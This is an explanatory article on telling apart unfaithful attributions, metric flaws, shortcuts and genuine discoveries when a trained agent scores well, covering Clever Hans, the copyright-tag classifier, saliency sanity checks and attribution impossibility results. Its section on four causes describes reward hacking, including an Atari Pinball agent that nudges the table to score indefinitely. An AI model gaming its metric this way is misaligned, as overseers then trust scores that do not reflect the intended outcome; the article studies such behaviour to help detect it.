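# How to diagnose a learned agent that scores well but whose explanations look implausible

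## The problem, its terms and its four possible causes

A system that learned from examples or trial and error can score well on a test while the explanations of its decisions highlight things that seem irrelevant to the task. An image classifier may respond to the corner of a photograph, and a game-playing program may ignore the parts of the screen a human player would watch. Diagnosing such a system means finding out whether the explanation is wrong, whether the test rewards the wrong thing, whether the system relies on a coincidence that will not last, or whether it has found something useful that people did not know.

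### Clever Hans and the copyright tag

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Hans that tapped its hoof to answer questions about arithmetic, dates and music. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a vet, a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (1907, in English 1911). Hans was right in 90 to 100% of trials when the questioner knew the answer, and in at most 10% when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, Hans got 6% of 35 answers right when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could.

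Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small movements of the questioner's head. Hans started tapping when the head bent slightly forward. When the count reached the right number, questioners unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Questioners who held these movements back got wrong answers, and anyone who made them on purpose could control the tapping.

Von Osten believed that Hans heard the question even when the questioner only spoke it inwardly, and his tests seemed to support this. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when von Osten thought he had shut out the sound, and all 28 right when he let it through. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans also answered correctly with the sound supposedly shut out. The blinders had also misled people at first. With a smaller pair, nobody could tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered over the edge, and he was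 right in 72% of those. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have put Hans's success without sight at about 53% and concluded that he did not need to see.

More than a century later, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) described a similar case in an image classifier in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that works from summary statistics of small image patches. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse". The researchers then computed which pixels had contributed to each classifier's answer. These centred on the horse and rider for the network, but on the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About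 a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag in that corner, which had gone unnoticed.

The researchers then cut the tag out of horse images, which weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision considerably but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". But the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by plain blue padding, which the researchers had added to the borders of images because the network accepted only square ones. People who inspected the explanations for all twenty categories by hand had missed this, but an automatic grouping of the explanations revealed it. The horse analysis has since become a worked example for analysis tools, and *Software for dataset-wide XAI* includes a recreation of it.

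### Terms

An agent is a trained system that chooses actions or outputs based on what it observes, such as a program that plays video games or a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. A predictor with a single output, such as a risk score or an image label, is also an agent when somebody uses that output in a decision. A metric is the rule that turns an agent's behaviour into a score, such as points in a game or the share of test images labelled correctly. The intended outcome is what the agent's users want it to achieve, and the metric should measure that outcome.

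A cue is a feature of the input that the agent's decisions depend on, such as the jerk of the head for Hans or the copyright tag for the Fisher vector classifier. An intervention is a deliberate change to the input, the environment or the model's internals, made to see how the agent's behaviour changes. Pfungst's blinders and the tag on the Ferrari were both interventions.

An attribution explains a decision by giving each part of the input a number for its importance. An attribution drawn over an image is called an attribution map, or saliency map. Gradient methods, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, take the partial derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, ∂S/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. Occlusion, as in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013),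 covers one region of the image after another with a grey square and records how the classifier's output changes. Shapley-type methods, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) brought together under the name SHAP, use a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. They add the features one at a time in every possible order, record how much the output changes when each feature is added, and average those changes for each feature. The number of feature combinations doubles with every extra feature, so in practice people approximate the average. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews methods for doing this.

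An invented example shows how the results can differ. Suppose a classifier's score for "horse" is 0.1 for an image with neither a tag nor a horse shape, 0.3 with the shape alone, 0.8 with the tag alone and 0.9 with both. For the image with both, occlusion gives the tag 0.6 (the fall from 0.9 to 0.3) and the shape 0.1. The tag's Shapley value is 0.65, the average of its effect when added first (0.7) and when added second (0.6). The shape's is 0.15, and the two values add up to the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. A gradient might be close to zero for both if the score has levelled off near its maximum. Lapuschkin and colleagues say in their appendix that gradients describe how the score varies around the given image and, strictly speaking, do not explain the decision. Their own method passes the output back through the model layer by layer, so that the pixel scores sum to the output.

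An explanation is plausible if it convinces people because it matches how they would decide, and faithful if it is correct about what produced the agent's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping the two strictly apart, because people who look at an explanation judge its plausibility and cannot tell whether it is faithful. Anyone who already understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because the nicer-looking explanations would come with the correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decides.

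Implausibility alone is therefore not evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. A bad decision can have a faithful explanation, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this point about language models that explain their own wrong answers. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg think nobody is likely to find a perfectly faithful explanation, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, which may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

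### Four causes

When an agent scores well but its explanation looks implausible, one possible cause is that the explanation is unfaithful. The agent's actual grounds for its decisions differ from the ones shown and may be sensible, so the fault lies in the explanation method. For example, some attribution maps highlight a watermark regardless of what the model has learned about it.

The fault may instead lie in the scoring. A metric flaw is a fault in a metric's definition or code that lets an agent score well without achieving the intended outcome. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the score by exploiting such a flaw. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a neural network that played the Atari game Pinball at a level beyond human players. It moved the ball into a scoring switch four times to activate a multiplier, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over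 a switch, scoring indefinitely. The attribution maps did not highlight the flippers, which looks wrong for pinball, but the maps matched the behaviour because the agent was not using the flippers. On a real table, a few strong shoves would trigger the tilt mechanism. Whether the game's scoring counts as flawed depends on what people want from the agent. Lapuschkin and colleagues grant that nudging is a rational choice for a player who only wants points.

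A shortcut is a cue that predicts success in the training and test data but not in the conditions of use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) applies the word to the decision rule built on such a cue. It describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The classifier had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Game-playing agents take shortcuts too. For example, some agents for the video game Pong follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

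People can easily confuse a shortcut with a metric flaw, since the score is misleading in both cases. With the copyright tag, however, the metric was sound, because the tagged pictures did show horses and the classifier labeled them correctly. The problem appears when pictures lack the tag. Ordinary test sets do not reveal this because, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the test portion of a data set often contains the same coincidences as the training portion.

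Researchers do not agree on a formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use: a feature that works on similar data but fails when the data change, a feature whose link to the right answer is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can disrupt. The definition given above is a version of the first. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, similarly call correlations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. The choice matters for diagnosis because, under the definition used here, a non-causal cue that keeps working wherever people use the agent is not a shortcut. The same cue may therefore be a shortcut for one user and harmless for another.

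The remaining possibility is that the agent is right and people have something to learn. The agent may be using a valid unfamiliar correlation, which is a cue that people did not recognise as relevant but that still predicts success in the conditions of use. Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that deep networks may succeed on some large data sets because they pick up features that are not transparent to human researchers. In the appendix mentioned above, Lapuschkin and colleagues cite a classifier that located splice sites in long gene sequences. Its explanations showed which short patterns of base pairs had decided the classification, which could help biologists decide where to look next. Geirhos and colleagues, whose main concern is shortcuts, also accept that agreement with human judgement is not always the aim, since in medicine people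 may want a system that improves on it.

These causes can occur together. An attribution map can be right about one cue and miss another. The Pinball agent exploits the scoring, and it would also fail under changed conditions, such as a software update that punished nudging. A single agent can also use several cues. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the Fisher vector classifier's explanations for horse pictures, they found four strategies: horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The tag is a clear shortcut, but the hurdles might work quite well at a showjumping event and badly in a field. A diagnosis therefore applies to one cue in a given set of conditions, and finding one fault does not rule out the others.

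### Splitting the gap between test and use

Part of the diagnosis needs no explanation at all, only three measurements. The test metric is the score on the benchmark. The test outcome is how often the agent achieved the intended outcome in those same test episodes, which usually takes a slower and more careful check than the metric. The deployed outcome is how often it achieves the intended outcome in use. Then:

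test metric − deployed outcome = (test metric − test outcome) + (test outcome − deployed outcome)

The part in the first pair of brackets is the metric gap, and the part in the second pair is the conditions gap.

Suppose a company has a language-model agent that handles customers' requests. An automatic checker marks 92% of the test requests as solved, but the agent solves 68% of real requests, a loss of 0.24. The company then has people review the test requests by hand. If they find that the agent solved 70% of them, the metric gap is 0.92 − 0.70 = 0.22 and the conditions gap is 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02. The checker is passing work that it should fail, so the company should look at the metric. If they find that the agent solved 90%, the metric gap is 0.02 and the conditions gap is 0.22. The checker was about right, and something changed between the test and real use. A shortcut is one possible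 cause. Without the hand review, the company could not tell these cases apart, although the first calls for a better checker and the second for different test data or a different agent.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split on real data. It reanalyses a randomised trial in which language models named the right medical condition in 95% of benchmark cases, while members of the public who consulted the same models did so in 34%. Replacing doctors' descriptions of the cases with patients' own lowered the models' score to 83%, and replacing single questions with conversations lowered it to 64%. The paper attributes these 31 points to differences in the task. It attributes the remaining 30 to "outcome assumptions", mainly the assumption that the model's answer would be the final decision, when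 users actually decided for themselves.

Their categories do not match the two gaps exactly. A user who overrides a correct answer would fall under the conditions gap here, unless the test also included users. Raman and colleagues also warn that the figures may not apply to other cases. The split of the 31 points between the patients' descriptions (12) and the conversations (19) depends on which change comes first, although the total does not. Still, a benchmark score alone would not have shown any of this loss.

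The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any three numbers, but the numbers are informative only if all three use the same scale. For example, before subtracting a share of satisfied customers from a Pinball score, someone has to convert both to a common unit, such as the share of episodes that succeed.

Errors can also cancel. If, out of 100 requests, the checker passes 15 failures and fails 15 successes, the metric gap is zero, even though an agent could be exploiting the checker in all 15 false passes. Comparing the metric with the outcome for each episode avoids this. Averaging across groups of people may likewise hide a large loss for a few of them. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method that searches for such groups.

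Another weakness of the conditions gap is that harder cases can produce it without any shortcut. Suppose an agent succeeds in 94% of easy cases and 54% of hard ones. If 90% of the test cases are easy, the test outcome is 0.90. If only 35% of the cases in use are easy, the deployed outcome is 0.68. These match the invented company's figures, although no cue has stopped working. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues more generally that even a comparison between two models depends on how a benchmark distributes its cases across levels of difficulty, and it bounds how far a mismatch with the target can distort the comparison.

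*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for separating the causes of the conditions gap. In its example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job is right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. Accuracy may be lower in Maryland because it has more of the kinds of people the model was already often wrong about, because people of the same kind have different chances of having a job in the two states, or because Maryland has kinds of people who are rare or absent in West Virginia.

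To separate these, Cai and colleagues reweight the data into a shared population, made up of the kinds of people common in both states. Write P for West Virginia, Q for Maryland and S for the shared population, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error on people with features x in each state. The rise in error is then:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

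Here E with a subscript is an average over that population. The middle bracket compares R_Q with R_P on the same shared people, so it measures a change in how features relate to the outcome. The outer two brackets measure a change in who the people are. One can also run the calculation on a chosen feature instead of the whole input. A large middle bracket then suggests that the feature's link to the outcome is unstable, which is close to the definition of a shortcut. Someone must first know which feature to choose, and a faithful explanation helps with that.

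### Why a faithful explanation does not separate a shortcut from a discovery

Imagine a classifier that labels a scan "ill" when it finds a small bright patch near the edge. In the test data, 90% of the scans with the patch come from ill patients. An attribution map highlights the patch, and erasing the patch changes the label, so the map is probably faithful.

Suppose the patch is a marker that one hospital, which has many severe cases, puts on its films. At other hospitals, different equipment leaves a similar patch, and only half of the patients whose scans show it are ill. In this case, the patch is a shortcut. Suppose instead that the patch is an early sign of the disease that radiologists had never described, and that 90% of patients with it are ill at every hospital. In this case, it is a valid unfamiliar correlation. The classifier has the same weights in both cases, and its test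 score, its attribution map and the effect of erasing the patch are also the same. These results concern how the classifier's decision depends on the patch, but the cases differ in how the patch relates to the disease at other hospitals. Even a completely faithful explanation of the classifier doesn't contain that information.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. Three rules correctly classify the training pictures and any test pictures of the same kind: judge by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. A faithful explanation could show that the network goes by position. But to show that this rule fails, they had to test the network on new pictures with the objects in other places,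 and it did no better than guessing.

In the copyright case, people reached a verdict as soon as they saw the map because they already knew that horses do not come with copyright tags. The link between tags and horses was sound within the flawed data set, where Lapuschkin and colleagues call it "completely valid". When a cue is unfamiliar, people have no such knowledge, and their sense that it looks irrelevant is weak evidence. They can still use the explanation to decide which cue to vary and where to look for conditions in which it might stop predicting success.

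### What each cause predicts

A check is worth running only if it could show that the explanation under test is wrong, a requirement that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls independence. Checking whether the explanation agrees with a reader's expectations does not meet this requirement. The table lists checks that do, in the order one would run them, with the result to expect when each cause acts alone. Checks on the explanation come first, to avoid spending weeks testing a cue that the agent ignores. If a map stays the same when the model's weights are random, that is strong evidence against the map, but a map that changes may still be wrong. Only the last two checks distinguish a shortcut from a valid but unfamiliar correlation.

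| Check | Unfaithful explanation | Metric flaw | Shortcut | Valid unfamiliar correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model random weights and compute the attribution again | May hardly change | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Alter the highlighted cue, or the reason that a written explanation gives | Decision stays the same | Decision changes | Decision changes | Decision changes |
| Look for ways to earn the score without doing the task | None that the agent uses | At least one that the agent uses | None that the agent uses | None that the agent uses |
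| Measure the intended outcome on the test episodes | Close to the metric | Well below the metric | Close to the metric | Close to the metric |
| Change the cue in the environment and keep the task the same | Performance holds | Score falls if the exploit depends on the cue | Performance falls | Performance falls |
| Measure the outcome in new conditions, on cases of similar difficulty | No loss that follows the highlighted cue | Outcome low in old and new conditions alike | Outcome falls where the cue no longer goes with success | Outcome holds |
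| Work out why the cue predicts success | Nothing to work out, since the agent does not use the cue | The cue helps the agent exploit the metric | An accident of how the data arose | A reason that people can check, if they find one |

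## Checking whether an attribution map describes the agent at all

An attribution map may highlight parts of an image because of the image itself or the attribution method, regardless of what the agent has learned. One can test for this by changing the agent and checking whether the map changes too. The table lists four comparisons, all on the same test images.

| Compute the map again with | If the map hardly changes | If the map changes a lot |
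|---|---|---|
| The same network with random weights | The map does not depend on what the agent learned, so set it aside | The map depends on the weights in some way, but may still be wrong |
| The same kind of agent, trained again from other random starting points | The map is stable, as an edge detector's output would also be | The agents use different cues, or the method is noisy. Alter the cue for each agent to find out which |
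| Another attribution method | Weak support, because methods can share a bias | At least one map is misleading, or the methods measure different things |
| A control agent that never saw the suspect feature in training | The highlight is no evidence that the agent learned to rely on the feature | If the highlight is much stronger for the agent than for the control, it probably reflects something learned |

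### Random weights and repeated training

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers they randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

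Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after the researchers had randomised many layers. The ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions also stayed similar, but when the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original fell to about zero almost immediately. This is easy to miss when comparing the maps by eye, so it is better to calculate the correlation both with and without signs.

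Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorise their training images and do no better than guessing on new ones, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. This test takes longer because it requires training another network.

The outcome of the random-weights test depends on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images. A method's published result is only a rough guide, so running the test on one's own data is worthwhile.

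Repeated training is harder to interpret, since two agents with equal scores may use different cues. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed this ambiguity by building a data set in which they knew which words a model had to use. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article in the first half of each review to "a" or "the" depending on the label. They also changed the articles in the second half, but without any link to the label. A model could only do well by using the articles in the first half, which made up 4.1% of the words.

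The researchers trained eleven models, all over 97% accurate. They then looked at the attention weights, which this type of model uses to average its representations of the words and which people often read as an explanation. On average, 15.9% of the attention fell on the informative articles, but the standard deviation between training runs was 25.7 percentage points. The models all depended on the same small set of words, so the variation was a fault of attention as an explanation.

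### A watermark that mattered and one that did not

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested the fourth comparison most directly, in *Feature salience*. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, and the third version had no watermark. They trained convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

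They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen dog a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

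The classifiers trained on confounded data had learned the shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs. Those trained on balanced data did equally well on every test set. A useful attribution map should therefore look different for the two groups.

Clark and colleagues computed maps with five methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the discovery of the copyright tag on the horse pictures. For every test image, with and without the watermark, they calculated

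relative importance = (average importance of a pixel in the watermark area) / (average importance of a pixel in the whole image)

The ratio was about 2 when the image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, whichever data the classifier had been trained on. Across all three groups, the watermark's presence in the image explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training data had been confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in classifiers trained without any watermarks. In comparisons that included these classifiers, the training data explained more of the variance, up to 33%, but the effect ran in the opposite direction from what someone looking for shortcuts would expect.

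The maps also looked much like the output of a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours. To separate the effect of edges from that of brightness, the researchers inverted the colour code, so that 1 stood for the darkest value instead of the brightest, and repeated the experiment. The pictures contained the same information and the classifiers did equally well. But Gradient SHAP and one LRP variant now gave the watermark area less importance with the watermark than without it, while Deconvolution and the other LRP variant still gave it more.

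This is probably because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a baseline of zero, a pixel whose value is close to zero gets an attribution close to zero, however much the classifier depends on it. Gradient SHAP has a similar factor. With the inverted code, the methods disagreed, so the third comparison in the table would have caught this problem. With the usual code, all five agreed, which would have been misleading for two of the three groups of classifiers.

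A second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, used the lightness of the whole image instead of a watermark. AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the researchers removed the link between lightness and the label. For every method except Deconvolution, the importance assigned to lightness varied mainly with the brightness of the test image.

These results are strong evidence against treating a highlighted watermark as a sign that the classifier learned a shortcut. They are weaker evidence that the maps were unfaithful, because Clark and colleagues tested whether a feature's importance in the map follows its information about the target, not whether the classifier responds to the feature. A watermark may well change the output of a classifier that has never seen one. The AUROC of such a classifier fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had a watermark, so some of the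 highlighting may have been correct. The researchers also discarded the signs of the attributions, and in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments the signs were what changed when the weights did. They used one standard type of network with default settings, and did not test Grad-CAM, plain gradients or occlusion.

Clark and colleagues say their findings challenge the copyright-tag case. They also question Atari maps, where the important objects stand out against plain backgrounds. However, the evidence from cutting and pasting the copyright tag does not depend on the map.

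### Features that help without carrying information

Another reason the classifiers trained on balanced data might give weight to the watermark is that it may act as a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the target but helps a model remove noise from a feature that does.

Suppose a model has to work out people's body weight y from two measurements. The first, x₁, is the reading on a scale when they stand on it fully dressed. The second, x₂, is the weight of their clothes, and heavier people do not wear heavier clothes. Then:

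x₁ = y + x₂, so y = x₁ − x₂

The best model has a weight of +1 on x₁ and −1 on x₂. For someone who weighs 73 kg dressed (x₁) and whose clothes weigh 3 kg (x₂), it correctly gives 70 kg. A gradient attribution gives the two features equal importance apart from the sign, even though the weight of the clothes alone does not help predict body weight and has zero correlation with y. A model without x₂ would do worse because it could not subtract the weight of the clothes.

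A watermark over a dog's fur changes the pixels underneath. A network can classify images more accurately by recognising the watermark and correcting for it, even if watermarks are equally common on cats and dogs. A map that highlights the watermark is then faithful, but the watermark is not a shortcut. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" such a model would be unnecessary and might make it worse.

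You can tell the two apart by checking whether the feature alone is associated with the target in the training data. For the watermark, this means comparing the share of cat pictures that have one with the share of dog pictures that do. If the shares are equal, the watermark is not a shortcut by itself, though it may be a suppressor or have no use at all. It could still be a shortcut in combination with another feature, for example if it marked dogs in outdoor pictures and cats in indoor ones. Suppressors can also cause failures when conditions change. For example, the weight model would go wrong if someone started recording the weight of the clothes in pounds.

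### Removing the highlighted features

A removal test checks the map more directly against the agent's behavior. You rank the parts of the input by their attribution, delete the top 5%, then the top 10% and so on, and record how far the agent's output or accuracy falls each time. You then repeat the test, deleting the same number of parts at random. If the map is faithful, deleting the highly ranked parts should cause a much larger drop.

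The main weakness is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the agent's training data. If a classifier was trained on ordinary photographs, covering a bird's head with a grey square may lower the output because the head is missing or because the square is unfamiliar, and the test cannot distinguish these causes. Filling the gap with black, blur or the average colour can give different results for the same map.

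One remedy is to fill the masked region less conspicuously. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) find the region of an image that shows a named concept, such as a smile, and try seven ways of filling it. They keep the one that best removes the concept, as judged by a separate vision-language model. They report that their method agrees better with the true importance of concepts than earlier methods do, but they also measured true importance by masking, which favours their method. They acknowledge this problem and ran a further experiment to address it.

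Another remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing features. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained a language model to reconstruct text with some tokens masked, so an input with a masked word resembles its training data. This helps when building a new model, but not when diagnosing an existing one.

A third approach is to delete the features from the training data as well and retrain the agent. Zhou and colleagues point out that this can reject a correct map. Suppose an agent uses only the first of two equally good features. If someone deletes that feature and retrains, the new agent learns to use the second and scores just as well, so the first looks unimportant even though the original agent depended on it completely.

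Redundant features also mislead removal tests that don't involve retraining. Suppose a classifier answers "horse" if it finds a copyright tag or a saddle, and an image has both. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the answer, so both look useless. Deleting both does change it, which is a reason to delete features in groups as well as one at a time. Removal tests also reward maps that highlight suppressors, which is right for finding what the agent uses but not for finding which features predict the target.

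### Planting a cue and looking for it

With a natural data set, nobody knows in advance what a correct map would look like, so Zhou and colleagues made data sets where they did know. They randomly labelled photographs of two bird species, so that nothing in the original picture could predict the label. Then they altered only the positively labelled photographs, by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A classifier that ignored the alteration would be right half the time on average. Its chance of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰, so a classifier that does reach it must be using the alteration.

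They trained 100 classifiers this way, and 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these 70, nearly all the attribution should fall inside the altered region. They tried gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one image). None came consistently close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

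The methods were worse at finding a watermark when its absence caused a negative answer than when it was present. As a classifier became more accurate during training, it depended more on the alteration, so the share of attribution on the alteration should have risen. This happened clearly only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP was also better at finding watermarks in larger type, but people most need help finding inconspicuous artefacts.

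Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone analyses the real agent. This involves training a copy that has to use a known feature, then checking whether the intended attribution method highlights that feature. The planted feature should resemble the suspected one in size, contrast and position, since a method that finds a large watermark may still miss a faint change of hue. It also makes sense to combine the dry run with Clark and colleagues' controls by planting the same feature where it has no link to the label. If the method highlights the feature equally in both cases, it is detecting that the feature is in the image rather than that the agent uses it.

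### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of these failures do not come from poor implementation. Their theorems cover methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have. A method is complete if its attributions for an input x add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the model's output minus its average output over some baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. For such a sum, the two properties together force the attribution of feature j to be

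φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

This compares the function's value here with its average over the baseline. It contains nothing about what happens when xⱼ changes a little.

A zero attribution does not show that a model ignores a feature, and a positive one does not show that increasing the feature would raise the score. In a model that scores loan applications partly by income, an applicant whose income contributes exactly the average amount to the score gets an attribution of zero for income, even if a slightly higher income would raise the score sharply. Another applicant's income may get a positive attribution because it contributes more than average, even if a small change in income would not affect the score.

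The general theorem concerns a user who looks only at the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near x, for example that it ignores the feature or that it responds to it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. Two models can therefore behave differently in exactly the respect that interests the user and still have the same attribution. For any rule the user adopts,

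specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where each is the guaranteed rate of correct decisions in one of the two cases. Tossing a coin achieves the same. The proof needs only that some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood of x, and that the models can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can.

This result covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image data sets. They checked whether attributions could show if changing a feature by up to 10% of its range would raise the output, or affect it much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. However, the image experiments tested individual pixels, so they are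 less relevant than the table experiments to a person looking for a watermark, who cares about a whole region.

The theorems do not rule out every use of attribution. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. The main theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear, although nothing guarantees that other methods work. A user may also have other information about the model, and can use the attribution only to choose what to test.

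The theorems do not limit people who query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels moves a model's output by more than 1%. The test would never raise a false alarm and would detect over 90% of real effects, if the output cannot change faster than the input. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

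*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for methods that assign importance to each feature individually, and it holds even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The paper also shows that assigning importance to groups of features can avoid the problem.

### The case for using attributions to find shortcuts

People who use attributions can reply that a direct test requires someone to suspect a particular artefact first. Someone who knows about a watermark can compare images with and without it, but for most data sets nobody can list every possible artefact beforehand. A map that is often wrong may still point to something worth testing. Recent methods compare many maps to try to make these suggestions more reliable.

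*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang et al., 2026) studies classifiers that take both an image and a text. Its method generates realistic edits that change the classifier's answer, which reduces the problem of strange inputs. It then works out how much of the change comes from the image, the text and their combination, and flags decisions where this division is unusual. When the researchers planted shortcuts in 2% of synthetic digit cases and 6% of chest X-ray cases, the method separated decisions that relied on them from others with an AUROC of 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the X-rays. But Hasić and colleagues warn that common shortcuts may look typical, so the method might not flag an agent that uses the same one in most of its decisions.

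OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, introduced, includes a control model of the kind recommended above. It tests whether a classifier relies on a particular attribute, such as a person's sex, and compares three models:

- the test model, which is the one under suspicion
- a baseline model, trained for the same task on data in which the attribute has little or no link to the label
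- an attribute model, trained to predict the attribute itself

For each model and test image, OSCAR divides the attribution map into regions and ranks them by average importance. It then takes each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per model: R_T for the test model, R_B for the baseline and R_A for the attribute model. The main measure is a partial correlation. OSCAR predicts R_T from R_B by linear regression and keeps the errors e_T, does the same for R_A to get e_A, and calculates corr(e_T, e_A). A high value means that the test model departs from the baseline in the same regions as the attribute model. If some regions get high importance in all three models because they are bright or full of edges, the regression should remove much of that effect.

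In one experiment on recognising blond hair, only 50 of the test model's 10,000 training photographs showed blond men or women who were not blond. The partial correlation was 0.96 for one type of network and 0.85 for another. As the researchers added more of these exceptions, the partial correlation fell and eventually became negative. With chest X-rays, it fell towards zero while the plain correlation between R_T and R_A hardly changed, so the method would have missed the difference without the baseline model. The correlations were stable when the researchers retrained the models from other starting points.

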